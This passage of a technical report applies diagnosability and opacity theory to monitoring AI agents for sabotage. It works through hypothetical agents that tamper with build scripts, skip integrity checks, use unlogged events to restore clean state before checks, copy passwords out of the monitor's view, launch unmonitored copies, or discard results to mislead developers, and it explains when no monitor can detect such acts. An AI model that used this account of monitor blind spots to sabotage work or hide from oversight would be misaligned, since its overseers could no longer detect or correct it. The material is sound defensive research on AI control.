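A common response is to add a silent loop wherever a run can end, so that every run formally continues forever. Cassez does this and argues that it leaves the verdict unchanged because an outside observer sees no difference. *A remark on diagnosability verification* (Zhang, 2026) gives a counterexample to the same claim in a 2011 paper by Moreira, Jesus and Basilio. In the counterexample, *f* leads from the starting state to a state with no outgoing transitions. A harmless path leads to another state, where an unobservable event *u* can repeat forever. Neither *f* nor *u* appears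 in the log.

No event follows *f* in this automaton, so the requirement "once *K* events have followed *f*, the monitor must be certain" is trivially met. The system is therefore diagnosable, even though the monitor will never detect the fault. If we add a loop labelled *u* to the state that *f* leads to, any number of events can follow *f* while the log remains the same as that of a harmless run, so the system is no longer diagnosable.

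The counterexample also works against Cassez's own definition, which doesn't require detecting a harmful run that ends before the bound. He is right that the added loop does not change what the observer sees, but it does change the number of steps after the fault, and the verdict also depends on that number.

*Decentralized Diagnosis of Event-Driven Systems for Safely Reacting to Failures* (Qiu and Kumar, 2005) also adds silent loops. Zhang notes that this is harmless under a stricter definition Qiu and Kumar published in 2006, which requires the monitor to be certain once the bound has passed or the run has ended. The table applies three possible requirements to Zhang's automaton, for any *K* of at least 1.

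| When the monitor must be certain | Original automaton | With the silent loop added |
|---|---|---|
| After *K* events | diagnosable | not diagnosable |
| After *K* events, or when the run ends | not diagnosable | not diagnosable |
| After *K* logged events | diagnosable | diagnosable |

The middle row is the sensible choice for sabotage, because an agent that can end its own session could otherwise do so to escape the requirement.

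Unlike a silent loop, a logged *end* event gives the monitor information. In Zhang's automaton only the harmful run stops, so an *end* entry would prove that *f* had happened, and the bound would be 1. In most agent systems honest sessions also end, often at the same points, so the entry doesn't show whether *f* happened. The modeller should include an *end* event only if the real log records one.

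### Waiting for an indicator event

Sometimes a harmful act has no effect until someone uses what the agent has tampered with. The heating system's stuck valve, for example, stays hidden until the controller tries to open it. If that wait could last forever, the system is undiagnosable under the 1995 definition.

Sampath and colleagues therefore also defined a weaker property, I-diagnosability. The modeller names one or more observable indicator events for each fault, such as the command to open the valve. The countdown starts at the first indicator after the fault, and the monitor must become certain of the fault within *n* further events. If no indicator follows the fault, the monitor does not have to detect it.

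Suppose the coding agent's team does not build the program in every round. After each report, the team either defers (logged as *defer*), and the agent starts another round, or builds (logged as *build*), and the integrity check runs. An agent that has tampered with the build script can leave the same log as an honest one as long as the team keeps deferring, so the system is not diagnosable. With *build* as the indicator, the system is I-diagnosable with a bound of 1, because after tampering, the event that follows *build* is *bad*.

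This weaker guarantee is enough if no harm can occur without the indicator. A backdoor in a build script does nothing until the script runs. The file of zeros in Lynch and colleagues' scenario had no effect until the training job loaded it, so loading the file would be a natural indicator. A copied password has no such indicator, since the agent may use it somewhere the monitor cannot see. The modeller also has to make sure every use of the tampered component counts as an indicator. If the agent can run the build script without producing a *build* entry, the damage can happen before the countdown to the deadline starts.

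### Detection before the damage

A fixed bound on detection delay may still be too long to prevent harm. Paoli and Lafortune addressed this in 2005 with safe diagnosability, which Paoli and colleagues restate in a later paper. The modeller lists sequences of events that must not happen after the fault. The system is safely diagnosable if it is diagnosable and, in every harmful run, the monitor detects the fault with certainty before any forbidden sequence is complete.

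Qiu and Kumar found a simple way to express the extra condition. If a run is still safe but could become unsafe with its next event, its log must differ from that of every harmless run, because the monitor must already be certain that the run is not harmless. They proved this for several monitors working separately, with a single monitor as a special case.

Suppose the coding agent's finished program goes live in an event called *deploy*, which is irreversible if the program contains a backdoor. If *deploy* comes straight after *report*, the last safe log is *edit*, *test*, *report*. An honest agent can produce the same log, so the system is not safely diagnosable, even if the integrity check runs afterwards and reveals the sabotage. If *deploy* can come only after the check, the last safe log ends in *bad*, and the system is safely diagnosable. Likewise, in Qiu and Kumar's example, moving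 the damage from the second event after the fault to the third reverses the result.

Timely detection is useful only if someone can act on it. Paoli and colleagues add a condition called safe controllability, under which a controller must be able to block at least one event between detection and the forbidden sequence. If the software deploys every program automatically as soon as the check finishes, the monitor will detect the backdoor but be unable to stop it. A release approval between *bad* and *deploy*, which a person or a program can withhold, would satisfy the condition.

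Often the damage depends on the clock and not on a particular event. Let *T* be the shortest time from the harmful act to irreversible damage, *R* the time needed to receive the last log entry, interpret it and intervene, and *g* the longest possible gap between events. Then a safe choice of bound satisfies

*K* ≤ (*T* − *R*)/*g*.

If Anthropic's minimum of a few days for most pathways to catastrophe means 72 hours and the response takes 24 hours, the monitor has 48 hours to detect sabotage. If events are never more than 12 hours apart, *K* can be at most 4, so the coding agent's bound of 3 is short enough. If the gap can be 24 hours, *K* can be at most 2, and a bound of 3 is too long. The formula is conservative because it assumes that every gap is as long as the longest. If *test* and *report* each take at most an hour and only the integrity check can take 24, the monitor will confirm sabotage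 within 26 hours, well within the 48 available.

If the agent can pause for as long as it likes, *g* has no limit, and a bound on the number of events does not limit the time to detection. The modeller can then state the deadline in hours and use a timed automaton, which adds clocks to the states. Timestamps may also count as evidence. In an example that Cassez takes from earlier work, an honest run logs *b* no more than 3 time units after *a*. If the fault can occur only after those 3 units, a late *b* reveals it, and the monitor is certain within 3 units of the fault. If the fault can occur after 2 units, *b* may arrive at 2.7 in both honest and faulty runs, so the system is not diagnosable.

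When the agent does damage through its own further actions, the modeller measures the allowable delay in events, and a faster agent leaves less time to detect it. Suppose an agent gains access to a confidential archive and would need 200 more events to copy all of it. If it can perform 10 events a minute and the company needs five minutes to stop it, it may get through 50 events after the monitor becomes certain. *K* must then be at most 149, so that the agent is stopped before the 200th event. This limit prevents the agent from copying the whole archive, but it may still copy some files. If losing even one file is unacceptable, the modeller has to count the events up to the first copy instead.

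Some acts do their damage immediately. Launching an unmonitored copy of an AI model on the company's own machines could be one, if the copy can act at once. The tolerable *K* is then 0, and no monitor can meet that limit for an act that its log does not record. The company would have to block the launch, or change the system so that a launch cannot go ahead until the monitor has received a record of it.

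## Checking whether a bound exists

Suppose a response team can tolerate a delay of at most four events. Whether any monitor can meet that deadline depends on the agent's automaton. Even the eight-state coding agent has infinitely many runs, so comparing them one at a time can't settle the question. But the agent has finitely many states, so two runs with the same log can occupy only finitely many pairs of states. Searching those pairs shows whether a bound exists. If there is a bound, the search also leads to the smallest one. Otherwise, it produces two runs that prove there is none.

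### Running two copies on one log

The test that Sampath and colleagues published in 1995 starts by building a diagnoser, an automaton that tracks every state consistent with the log. The computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of states. *A polynomial algorithm for testing diagnosability of discrete-event systems* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2001) avoids this growth by testing diagnosability without a diagnoser. It runs two copies of the agent's automaton on the same log. Engineers often call the combined automaton a twin plant, but this report uses the name "twin product".

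In Cassez's version, one copy is the full automaton, which can commit the harmful act *f* and records in its state whether it has done so. The other is an honest copy, with every arrow labelled *f* deleted. They move by four rules:

- Both copies begin in the starting state.
- If an event is logged, both copies must take it together.
- If an event is unlogged, one copy takes it while the other stays where it is.
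- Only the full copy can take *f*.

Each state of the twin product is a pair of states, with the full copy's state written first. Yin (2019) explains in *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* that a twin product tracks exactly the pairs of runs that leave the same log. If the product reaches a pair after *f* has occurred in the full copy, the monitor cannot be certain that the harmful act happened, because the log fits both a run with the act and a run without it.

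The product for the coding agent is small enough to write out in full:

```
(0,0)  --edit-->  (1,1)   --test-->  (2,2)   --report-->  (3,3)  --ok--> (0,0)
                  (1,1)   --f-->     (1',1)
(1',1) --test-->  (2',2)  --report-->  (3',3)
```

The full copy has eight states and the honest copy has four, so there could be 32 pairs, but only seven are reachable. Four form the honest round in the top line. The other three, (1',1), (2',2) and (3',3), come after the act. The product stops at (3',3) because the full copy can only log *bad* there and the honest copy can only log *ok*.

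There is no cycle among the three pairs that follow the act, so the ambiguity always ends. The longest path through them has two steps, *test* and *report*, so the least bound is 3, as in the comparison by hand. The cycle in the top line doesn't matter, since neither copy has committed *f* there.

In the tests of 2001 and 2002, the second copy can also commit *f*. For the coding agent, this doubles the number of reachable pairs to 14 but doesn't change the verdict. Cassez considers the difference minor in theory but useful in practice, because excluding *f* from the second copy makes the product smaller.

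### When the agent can skip the integrity check

Now suppose the integrity check is optional. After the report, the agent can skip it and start another round, which the log records as *skip*. This adds two arrows to the automaton, from 3 to 0 and from 3' to 0'.

Both copies can take *skip*, so the product no longer stops at (3',3):

```
(3',3) --skip--> (0',0) --edit--> (1',1)
```

The new pair (0',0) closes a cycle of the events *test*, *report*, *skip* and *edit*. Throughout the cycle, the full copy stays tampered, the honest copy stays clean, and their logs never diverge, so no bound exists.

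An auditor doesn't have to take this on trust, because the path to the cycle and the cycle itself spell out two runs:

- harmful: *edit*, *f*, then *test*, *report*, *skip*, *edit*, repeated *k* times
- harmless: *edit*, then *test*, *report*, *skip*, *edit*, repeated *k* times

Erasing *f* from the harmful run gives the harmless one, so their logs match. After *k* repetitions, 4*k* events have followed the act. Thus 25 repetitions refute a claim that a monitor can meet a bound of 100 events, and more repetitions refute any larger bound. The auditor can also show the engineers both runs and ask whether the real agent could skip the check 25 times in a row.

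Honest agents in this automaton can skip the check just as often as tampered ones, so a long series of *skip* events doesn't prove tampering, though the monitor sees every *skip* and may reasonably find the series suspicious. A tampered agent will be caught if it ever lets the check run, but it can keep skipping the check forever.

### Why the test is correct

Zhang's *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* gives the general condition for failure. Diagnosability fails exactly when the product has a path that starts at an initial state, passes through *f*, and then reaches a cycle in which the full copy moves at least once. Repeating the cycle extends the harmful run past any deadline while an honest run still matches its log.

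The converse follows from the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more items than boxes, some box holds at least two. If no bound exists, then for every number *n*, some harmful run stays ambiguous for more than *n* events after the act. When *n* is larger than the number of pairs in the product, the path must visit some pair twice, with the full copy moving between the visits, so it contains a cycle.

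The condition that the full copy moves is needed because of silent loops. If the coding agent can reread its files without a log entry while its build script is clean, but not after tampering, the product has a loop at (1',1) in which only the honest copy moves. Going round this loop lengthens the harmless run but leaves the harmful run three events from detection, so a test that counted the loop as a failure would be wrong. If the agent can also reread files after tampering, the full copy has its own silent loop, which does count as a failure.

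Cassez handles this by giving each pair a flag that shows whether the full copy made the latest move. The test then looks for an infinite path that keeps returning to pairs where the full copy has committed *f* and the flag is set. Yin adds an equivalent condition to the search for a cycle. According to Zhang's review, in 2008 Cassez and Tripakis removed the earlier tests' assumption that there are no silent loops.

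Büchi automata describe paths of this kind, so the auditor can use existing model checkers, programs that search automata for forbidden behaviour, instead of specialised software. Cassez recommends tools such as SPIN, partly because their input languages can describe more complicated systems than those of some dedicated diagnosis tools, and partly because they give a counterexample when the system fails the check.

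### The smallest bound and its ceiling

To check a deadline *K*, we can add a counter to the full copy that starts at 0 when *f* occurs and rises by one with each later event in that copy. The deadline fails if the search reaches any pair with the counter at *K*. In the original coding agent, the counter is 0 at (1',1), 1 at (2',2) and 2 at (3',3), so a deadline of 2 fails and a deadline of 3 holds.

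Cassez finds the smallest bound by binary search. If a bound of 64 holds, the search tries 32, and if 32 fails, it tries a value between the two. The search needs an upper limit to start from, which can be derived from the twin product. If the automaton has *Q* states, each state of the product after the act combines a state of the full copy, a state of the honest copy and the flag, so there are at most *Q* × *Q* × 2 = 2*Q*² combinations. If the ambiguity lasts for more than that many events, some combination must recur and form a cycle. A diagnosable automaton has no such cycle, so it always has a bound of at most 2*Q*².

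For the eight-state coding agent, the ceiling is 128, but the actual bound is 3. Counting only the pairs reached just after the full copy moves makes the flag unnecessary and lowers the ceiling to Yoo and Garcia's limit of *Q*². After the act, the full copy is always in one of the four primed states and the honest copy in one of the four unprimed ones, which leaves 16 pairs. The search reaches only three of them, so by the same argument the bound cannot exceed 3. The number of pairs reachable after the act is therefore also a ceiling, and the auditor knows it once the search finishes.

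Extending the deadline past the ceiling will not fix a failing monitor. If an eight-state agent can stay ambiguous for 128 events, it can stay ambiguous forever.

Delays can grow roughly as the square of the number of states. In an invented example, an agent's log shows either *upload* or *quiet* for each night. An honest agent may upload on any night except every eighth, when the server refuses its account. Just after one of those refused nights, the agent can tamper with its credentials. From then on it uses another account and uploads every seventh night, even on nights when the server would have refused the old one. Counting from the tampering, an honest agent could also have uploaded on nights 7, 14, 21 and so on, until night 56, the first multiple of both seven and eight. This automaton has 15 states, eight for the honest cycle and seven for the tampered one, and its least bound is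 56. With cycles of 71 and 70 nights, it would have 141 states and a bound of 4,970.

### What the test costs for one automaton

For an automaton with n states, Cassez's product has at most 4n² states, and a standard search for cycles takes time proportional to the product's size. An automaton with 10,000 states gives a product with up to 400 million, which an ordinary server can handle. Finding the smallest bound by binary search takes time proportional to at most about the fourth power of the automaton's size. Cassez also cites an earlier method by Yoo and Garcia that takes time proportional to n³.

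Jiang and colleagues report that the running time of their 2001 test grows as the fourth power of the number of states, which seems much worse than quadratic. Part of such a gap can come from whether one counts states or arrows. Zhang and Giua (2019), in *Revisiting delayed strong detectability of discrete-event systems*, calculate the size of a similar product of two copies. It has at most the square of the original number of states, but the number of arrows can grow as the fourth power because the same log entry may lead from one state to many others. In the coding agent, each event leads from a state to at most one other, so the number of arrows stays small.

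An auditor may care about several kinds of harmful act, such as planting a backdoor and copying a password. The test then runs once for each kind, so its running time grows linearly with the number of kinds, while that of the 1995 method grows doubly exponentially. In each run, the honest copy lacks only the act in question and may still commit the others, so a positive verdict means that the monitor can tell which act has happened. An auditor who only needs to know that some harm has occurred can label all of these acts *f* and run the test once.

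A much faster test is unlikely. *Diagnosability Verification for Automata and Petri Nets* (Miao, Jančar and colleagues, 2026) connects the question to the well-known problem of finding two binary strings, one from each of two lists, that never have a 1 in the same position. No known method is substantially faster than comparing every string in one list with every string in the other, and the orthogonal vectors conjecture is that none exists.

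Miao and colleagues turn the two lists into an automaton. For each string in the first list, say 10101, they add a branch on which the system logs that string, commits *f*, and can then log anything. For each string in the second list, say 01010, they add a harmless branch that can log any string with a 0 wherever 01010 has a 1, and then anything. This harmless branch can log 10101, so the harmful branch stays ambiguous forever. The automaton is diagnosable exactly when no such pair exists. A diagnosability test that took substantially less than quadratic time would therefore solve the string problem faster than the conjecture allows.

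The test also needs little memory if it is allowed to guess. It can guess two runs event by event and remember only the current pair of states, one earlier pair to recognise when the cycle closes, and a few flags. With 10,000 states, each state's number fits in 14 bits, so the two pairs take 56 bits. NL is the class of problems that such a guessing search can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's size. *A unified method to decentralized state inference and fault diagnosis/prediction* (Zhang, 2020) lists diagnosability for finite automata as NL-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in NL. Every problem in NL can be solved in polynomial time without guessing, which is consistent with the quadratic test.

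### Deadlines in hours

If the deadline is in hours, the modeller needs a timed automaton, whose clocks all run at the same rate. An event can reset a clock, an arrow can require a clock to be within a range, and a state can have a time by which the system must leave it.

In Cassez's example, where an honest *b* comes within 3 time units of *a*, the event *a* resets a single clock. The fault *f* can occur once the clock has passed a limit *α*, and *b* then follows by the time the clock reads 6. With *α* = 3, the bound is 3 units. An alarm raised as soon as 3 units have passed without *b* could be false, because the fault is inevitable by then but may not have happened yet. The monitor therefore has to wait for *b*, which can come nearly 3 units after the fault.

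With *α* = 2, the two runs that log *b* at 2.7 differ only at 2.5, when *f* occurs in one and a harmless silent step occurs in the other. No events follow *b* in either run, so waiting longer does not help the monitor tell them apart.

The twin product still works, but each copy needs its own clocks because clocks may reset at different times in the two runs. To test a deadline, Cassez adds a clock that starts when *f* occurs in the full copy. The deadline fails if the search reaches a pair in which this clock has run for the full time allowed.

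A clock can show infinitely many readings, so the search groups them into regions. Readings belong to the same region if they agree on the whole number of units each clock shows, on which clocks show an exact whole number, and on the order in which the others will reach their next one. Above the largest number in the automaton, the exact reading no longer matters. There are finitely many regions, but there can be a great many. With *L* states, *c* clocks, a largest number *M* and a deadline *Δ*, Cassez's limit for the product is

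(2*L*² + *L*) × (2*c* + 1)! × 2^(2*c* + 1) × *M*^(2*c*) × *Δ*.

Suppose the eight-state coding agent has a single clock, the longest time limit in its automaton is 24 hours, and the deadline is 48 hours. The formula gives about 180 million regions when these times are written in hours and about 39 trillion when they are written in minutes. A modeller should therefore use the coarsest unit in which every limit is a whole number.

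A model with clocks can also contain behaviour that no real system could produce. A harmful run might contain infinitely many silent events within a single minute, and a test that accepted this run as evidence would wrongly fail the system. The honest copy might reach a state in which time cannot pass, which would cut the harmful run short and make the test wrongly pass the system. Cassez solves the first problem by adding a component that ticks once per time unit and accepting only infinite paths on which it ticks for ever. To avoid the second, the modeller must check beforehand that time can always pass in the honest copy.

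For timed automata, checking diagnosability is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can do it using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the automaton, but every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. The problem is at least as hard as checking whether a timed automaton can reach a given state, which is already PSPACE-complete. Any such reachability question about an automaton without harmful acts can be turned into a diagnosability question by adding two silent loops at the given state, one labelled *f* and one harmless. If the automaton can reach the state, it can take either loop and leave the same log, so it is not diagnosable. If it can't, *f* never happens, so it is diagnosable.

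### Agents made of many components

The test's running time is quadratic in the number of states in the composed automaton. Masopust and Yin (2017) point out in *Complexity of Detectability, Opacity and A-Diagnosability for Modular Discrete Event Systems* that this number grows exponentially with the number of components. The table shows the worst case for components with five states each, assuming a computer that examines a billion pairs a second.

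| Components | States in the composed automaton | Pairs to examine | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | 9.8 million | 0.01 seconds |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 95 trillion | 26 hours |
| 12 | 244 million | 60 thousand trillion | 1.9 years |
| 20 | 95 trillion | 9 × 10²⁷ | 290 billion years |

The modeller writes down only 100 states for the 20 components. Each further component adds five states to the description and multiplies the number of pairs by 25.

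With *k* components of at most *n* states each, the time grows as *n*^(2*k*). Miao and colleagues report that this version of the problem is PSPACE-complete, and they show that any method whose exponent grows more slowly than linearly in *k* would refute another widely held conjecture. It is still unknown whether the 2 in the exponent can be lowered to a smaller constant. Memory is less of an obstacle, because a state of the whole system is a list of *k* component states. Even with 20 components, a guessing search needs to store only two pairs of these lists.

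Miao and colleagues take their proof of hardness from Yin and Lafortune. It uses a system in which each component has certain danger states and all the components share the act *f*, so *f* can happen only when they are all in danger states at once. The system can also log the same extra entry forever, from any state, before or after *f*, so no monitor could ever detect *f*. The system is therefore diagnosable only if *f* is impossible, and testing this requires determining whether all the components can reach their danger states together, which is itself PSPACE-complete. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be an act that requires a certain permission, an open network connection and an idle reviewer at the same moment.

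Miao and colleagues credit Masopust and Yin with showing that checking whether a bound exists probably cannot be done in polynomial time, even if the log records every event that components share. Better logs may create a bound where there was none, but checking for it can still take exponential time.

These are worst cases, and many combinations of states may be unreachable. The coding agent's components allow 256 pairs, for example, but the search visits only seven. Some model checkers build each pair only when the search reaches it, so they never store unreachable pairs.

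In *Diagnosability Testing with Satisfiability Algorithms*, Rintanen and Grastien convert the twin-product test into a satisfiability problem, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The formula can encode the conditions that two runs of a given length leave the same log, that only one of them contains *f*, and that they end in a cycle. Software for solving these formulas is highly developed, and Rintanen and Grastien describe the resulting test as very efficient.

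Both approaches can show early that no bound exists, because the search can stop at the first cycle it finds. Showing that a bound exists takes more work, since it requires proving that no reachable pair lies on such a cycle. If the automaton is too large for that, merging states may make it small enough for the search to finish.

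## Cases in which no monitor can detect the act

Sometimes the twin-product search finds a harmful run and a harmless run whose logs can match for ever. A more capable monitor does not help in such a case, because a simple script, a human expert and an advanced AI model would all see the same logs from both runs.

### Why a better monitor does not help

Suppose a harmful run *u* and a harmless run *v* produce the same log, so that *P*(*u*) = *P*(*v*). Any monitor *M* that reads only the log must give the same verdict on both runs, *M*(*P*(*u*)) = *M*(*P*(*v*)), so it either misses *u* or raises a false alarm on *v*. This is true however *M* works, so more intelligence or computing power cannot make it right about both runs.

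Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, prove the same result for AI agents that organise shared work among themselves. Their lemma covers any yes-or-no property of a system and anything an auditor might observe about it. They apply it to an auditor that sees which actions and outputs led to which others, but not what any of them were. Two teams can look identical to this auditor even when valid evidence supports only one team's work, so the auditor cannot always judge the work correctly.

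In their experiments on simulated teamwork with planted faults, the faults an auditor found depended on what it was shown. An auditor that saw only the agents' interactions found none of the badly assigned tasks, though it did fairly well at finding unsupported work. An auditor that saw only the tasks and their assignments found every badly assigned task but none of the unsupported work. An auditor with the full record found every fault of both kinds, which is unsurprising because the researchers derived the correct answers from that record.

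Randomizing the alarm does not help either. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm with probability *p* when it reads the log that *u* and *v* share. Zhang and colleagues point out that *p* must be 1 to never miss *u* and 0 to never raise a false alarm on *v*. The monitor misses *u* with probability 1 − *p* and raises a false alarm on *v* with probability *p*, so a monitor that catches *u* 90% of the time also accuses the honest agent in *v* 90% of the time.

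The proof assumes that the verdict depends only on the log. If a monitor can question the agent or order a new test, the modeller must include the questions and results as events in the log before comparing runs. In Lynch and colleagues' scenario, the project lead's direct question was one such event, and the agent's answer revealed the swap.

### Why the logs can match

The simplest reason no monitor can detect an act is that the act never affects anything the system logs, as in the password example. Making the log tamper-proof would not help, because an authentic record of part of a system's state does not cover the rest (Fernandez, 2026, *Reconstructive Authority Model*).

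In other systems, an event in the log would reveal the act, but that event can be postponed indefinitely, as with the coding agent that can skip its integrity check. People other than the agent can also postpone it, such as a team that keeps deferring the build.

An effect can also disappear before anyone examines it. Suppose the integrity check runs in every round, but an unlogged event *r* can return the build script and the finished program to their clean state just before the check. The damage may already have happened, for example if a colleague has run the tampered program. Four new states, marked with a double prime, record that the script is clean again but that the harmful act has occurred:

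```
3'  --r-->    3''  --ok-->    0''
0'' --edit--> 1''  --test-->  2''  --report--> 3''
```

The harmful run *edit*, *f*, *test*, *report*, *r*, *ok* leaves the log *edit*, *test*, *report*, *ok*, which is the same as the log of an honest round. The agent can then work honestly forever. In the twin product, *r* leads from (3',3) to (3'',3), and the next four events go through (0'',0), (1'',1) and (2'',2) back to (3'',3). Because of this cycle, the original bound of three events no longer holds, even though the check gives the right answer every time it runs.

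If *r* led back to state 3, the automaton would lose its record of the act. A search for a cycle in which the script stays tampered would then find none, and the system would seem to pass. But that search tests only whether the monitor detects tampering that lasts. The monitor does detect it, because if the script is still altered three events after *f*, the log contains *bad*. A modeller has to decide whether the monitor must detect every act of tampering or only tampering that lasts. Restoring events are also common when nobody is trying to hide anything, since companies routinely delete temporary machines after a job and new builds overwrite old files.

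Finally, a permitted act may leave the same log entries as the harmful one. Suppose a research agent is allowed to discard a borderline result that it considers unreliable, and the log records *discard*. An agent that discards the same result to mislead its developers leaves the same entry. Even a complete record of the agent's actions would not separate the two runs, because only its intent differs. To model this case, the automaton needs two events that produce the same log entry and lead to states with the same possible futures.

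Modellers can often avoid this problem by defining the harmful act by its effect. Anthropic's definition of sabotage, for example, applies regardless of motive. Under such a definition, discarding a sound result is harmful whatever the reason, and a monitor could detect it if the experiment were later repeated. The monitor would also flag honest mistakes, and it would still not show whether the agent was pursuing a dangerous goal.

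An auditor can use the twin product to work out which cause applies. At each pair of states after the act, the auditor looks for an exit, meaning an event that the full copy could log and no honest run could match. In the skippable-check model, the cycle contains an exit, because the full copy can log *bad* at (3',3). In the restoration model, the only exit is at (3',3), before the cycle, and *r* closes it. Neither the password model nor the discarded-result model has an exit after the act. To tell these two causes apart, the auditor has to ask the engineers whether any further record of the agent's behaviour could distinguish the run containing the act from the honest run.

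### When the altered behaviour rarely occurs

A change to an agent may leave no trace because the agent seldom meets the situations the change affects. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Are Aggregate Agent Traces Diagnosable?*, measured this effect in a simulated agent that sets hotel prices according to the time, the number of rooms left and the state of the market. They divided its pricing policy into 24 parts and tested each under three levels of demand, for 72 combinations. To create faults, they shifted the prices in some situations by one step. Their monitor received only summary statistics, such as the average change in the agent's pricing decisions.

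Before looking for a fault, the monitor checked whether it had enough data. The researchers split the unaltered agent's simulated runs into 15 batches. A combination qualified if at least 14 batches each contained at least 12 relevant observations, and 55 of the 72 combinations did. The monitor then required the same amount of data from the current agent, in the same batches as the reference data. If the data fell short, it abstained rather than reporting that it had found no fault. Of the 55 combinations, 54 met this requirement. In 44 planned observations, the unaltered agent never encountered any of the altered situations, and the monitor abstained in all 44.

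For the 54 combinations that passed, the researchers altered a set of situations that accounted for a chosen share of the agent's visits to that part of the policy. They picked the situations either at random or with a preference for those the agent visited often.

| Target share of visits affected | Detected, random choice | Detected, busy situations preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 of 54 | 0 of 54 |
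| 30% | 17 of 54 | 13 of 54 |
| 50% | 37 of 54 | 35 of 54 |
| 75% | 52 of 54 | 49 of 54 |
| 95% | 54 of 54 | 54 of 54 |

The share of the agent's visits that were to altered situations predicted detection better than the share of situations altered. Zhu and Chang compared two statistical models, one based on each measure, by their log loss, which penalizes confident errors most heavily. The model based on visits had a 29.3% lower log loss, a difference of 0.126 per observation (95% interval 0.059 to 0.192). Even a large alteration can be invisible if the agent hardly ever meets the situations it covers.

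The top row of the table shows that passing the data checks does not ensure detection. All 54 combinations had passed both checks, yet the monitor never detected an alteration that affected about 15% of visits. The checks apply to a whole part of the policy, but the alteration may affect only a small portion of that part.

A better algorithm would not have solved the problem. In an earlier phase of the project, Zhu and Chang hoped to locate faults with an exact search for the smallest set of parts that could explain the evidence. A simpler method that added one part at a time chose the same set in all 12 trial scenarios, because the test results already identified the altered part. If the agent never visits the altered part, neither method has the evidence to locate it.

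The study used one simulator and one size of price change. When the monitor compared the unaltered agent with itself, it raised no false alarms in the 20 parts of the policy it could judge, but with so few parts the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 13.9% at 95% confidence. A single false alarm would have raised that upper bound to 21.6%, above the researchers' limit of 20%. The results also depend on the environment. When demand is high, rooms sell faster and the agent spends more time with few rooms left, so a monitor may be able to judge a part of the policy in one season but not in another. The detection rates also describe faults that the researchers planted, whereas a detection bound has to cover the harmful run that gives the monitor the least evidence.

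### What a completed log can settle

Even after a run is over, and with no deadline, the log may not be enough to determine whether the run met a requirement. According to Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, a checker that is always right about a requirement exists exactly when any two runs with the same log either both meet the requirement or both violate it. The indistinguishability proof shows that this condition is necessary. It is also sufficient, because a checker can assign to each log the answer that all its runs share. This argument proves that a correct checker exists when the condition holds, but not that anyone can compute its answers.

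Huang applied the condition to 456 recorded runs of a telecom customer-service agent on tau2-bench. One rule was that the agent must not restore a phone line after a record has shown that its contract has ended. The log contains both the record and the restoration, so a monitor can check this rule from the log. A similar rule, that the agent must never restore a line whose contract has actually ended, depends on facts outside the log. If records can be out of date, two runs may leave the same log although the contract has ended in only one of them. The coding agent avoids this problem because *ok* can appear in its log only if the build script is clean.

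Checking requirements about where data came from, or where it may go, requires provenance records that ordinary logs lack. Huang also discusses an agent that selects true facts to mislead. Each fact passes a check, and the failure is in what the agent left out.

Other requirements concern several runs. For example, an agent may be required to behave the same way when only an irrelevant detail of its task changes, or whether or not it believes somebody is watching. Even a complete log of a single run cannot show whether the agent meets such a requirement.

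A monitor can also miss an act that is visible in the log. In 32 of the telecom runs, a record showed that a contract had ended, and in 30 of those the agent restored the line anyway. The benchmark scored 22 of the 30 as successes because its scores depended only on the outcome. A monitor trained on those scores caught none of the 30. Another, trained on violations of the rule, caught 22 but also raised 42 false alarms. A simple program that checked the rule directly found all 30.

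Huang combined four methods: the benchmark's scoring, the rule checker, a check on whether the agent's actions had support, and the monitor trained on outcomes. Together they flagged 407 runs. The remaining 49 are not evidence of good behaviour, because none of the four methods would flag a violation of a requirement that nobody had written down or that could not be checked from the log.

### Opacity: when the monitor can never be certain

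A system that fails the diagnosability test may still reveal many harmful acts. Opacity is a stronger property, under which no log ever proves that the act has happened. In symbols, with *u* ranging over harmful runs and *v* over harmless ones, a system is opaque if

(∀*u*) (∃*v*) [ *P*(*u*) = *P*(*v*) ].

For the act to be undetectable by any monitor, every harmful run must produce the same observations as some harmless run. Diagnosability can fail under a weaker condition. It fails if, for every proposed bound on the delay, some harmful run continues to match a harmless one for longer than that bound.

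| System | Diagnosable? | Opaque? |
|---|---|---|
| Original coding agent | yes, with bound 3 | no |
| Agent that can skip the check | no | no |
| Agent with the unlogged restoring event | no | no |
| Password copying | no | yes |

In the two middle rows, the log shows *bad* when an agent tampers with the script and is then checked, so a monitor is still worth running. In an opaque system, however, a monitor that must avoid false alarms can never raise an alarm, because every log could also have come from a harmless run.

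Researchers introduced opacity to protect secrets from observers. Bollig gives the example of a system in which outsiders may see general activity, such as logins, but must never be sure that someone has opened a confidential file. When the observer is a defender monitoring an AI agent, opacity is the worst result, because the defender can never be sure that the agent has committed sabotage.

The definition allows the observer to be certain that the secret act has *not* happened. In the password example, the monitor can rule out copying if the log shows that the file has never been open. Bollig also defines a two-sided version, which prevents this certainty too and suits secrets such as a person's health status.

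Opacity is harder to check than diagnosability. A search can disprove diagnosability with one pair of runs, so it only has to follow pairs of states. To disprove opacity, it has to find a log that fits a harmful run and no harmless run. A harmless run that fits the first ten entries may not fit the eleventh, while another harmless run fits all eleven, so the search must track every state a harmless run could have reached given the log so far. An automaton with 40 states has 1,600 pairs of states but about 1.1 trillion sets of states.

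The search still needs little memory. It can guess a log one entry at a time and remember only one harmful state and the current set of harmless states, which takes one bit per state. If the set becomes empty, the log proves that the harmful act has occurred, and the system is not opaque. Walter Savitch's theorem shows that an algorithm can do this search without guessing and still use only polynomial memory, so checking opacity is in PSPACE.

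It is also among the hardest problems in that class. Bollig proves this with the universality problem, which asks whether a finite automaton accepts every possible string when several arrows with the same label may leave one state. That problem is PSPACE-complete. The proof builds a system that begins with a hidden choice:

- If it commits the secret act, it logs any string at all and then an end marker.
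- If it does not, it logs a string that the automaton accepts and then the same marker.

An observer can be certain of the secret act only after reading a string that the automaton rejects. The system is therefore opaque exactly when the automaton accepts every string. Deciding whether an automaton accepts every string is the universality problem, so a fast test for opacity would also solve that problem quickly.

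### Systems that no algorithm can classify

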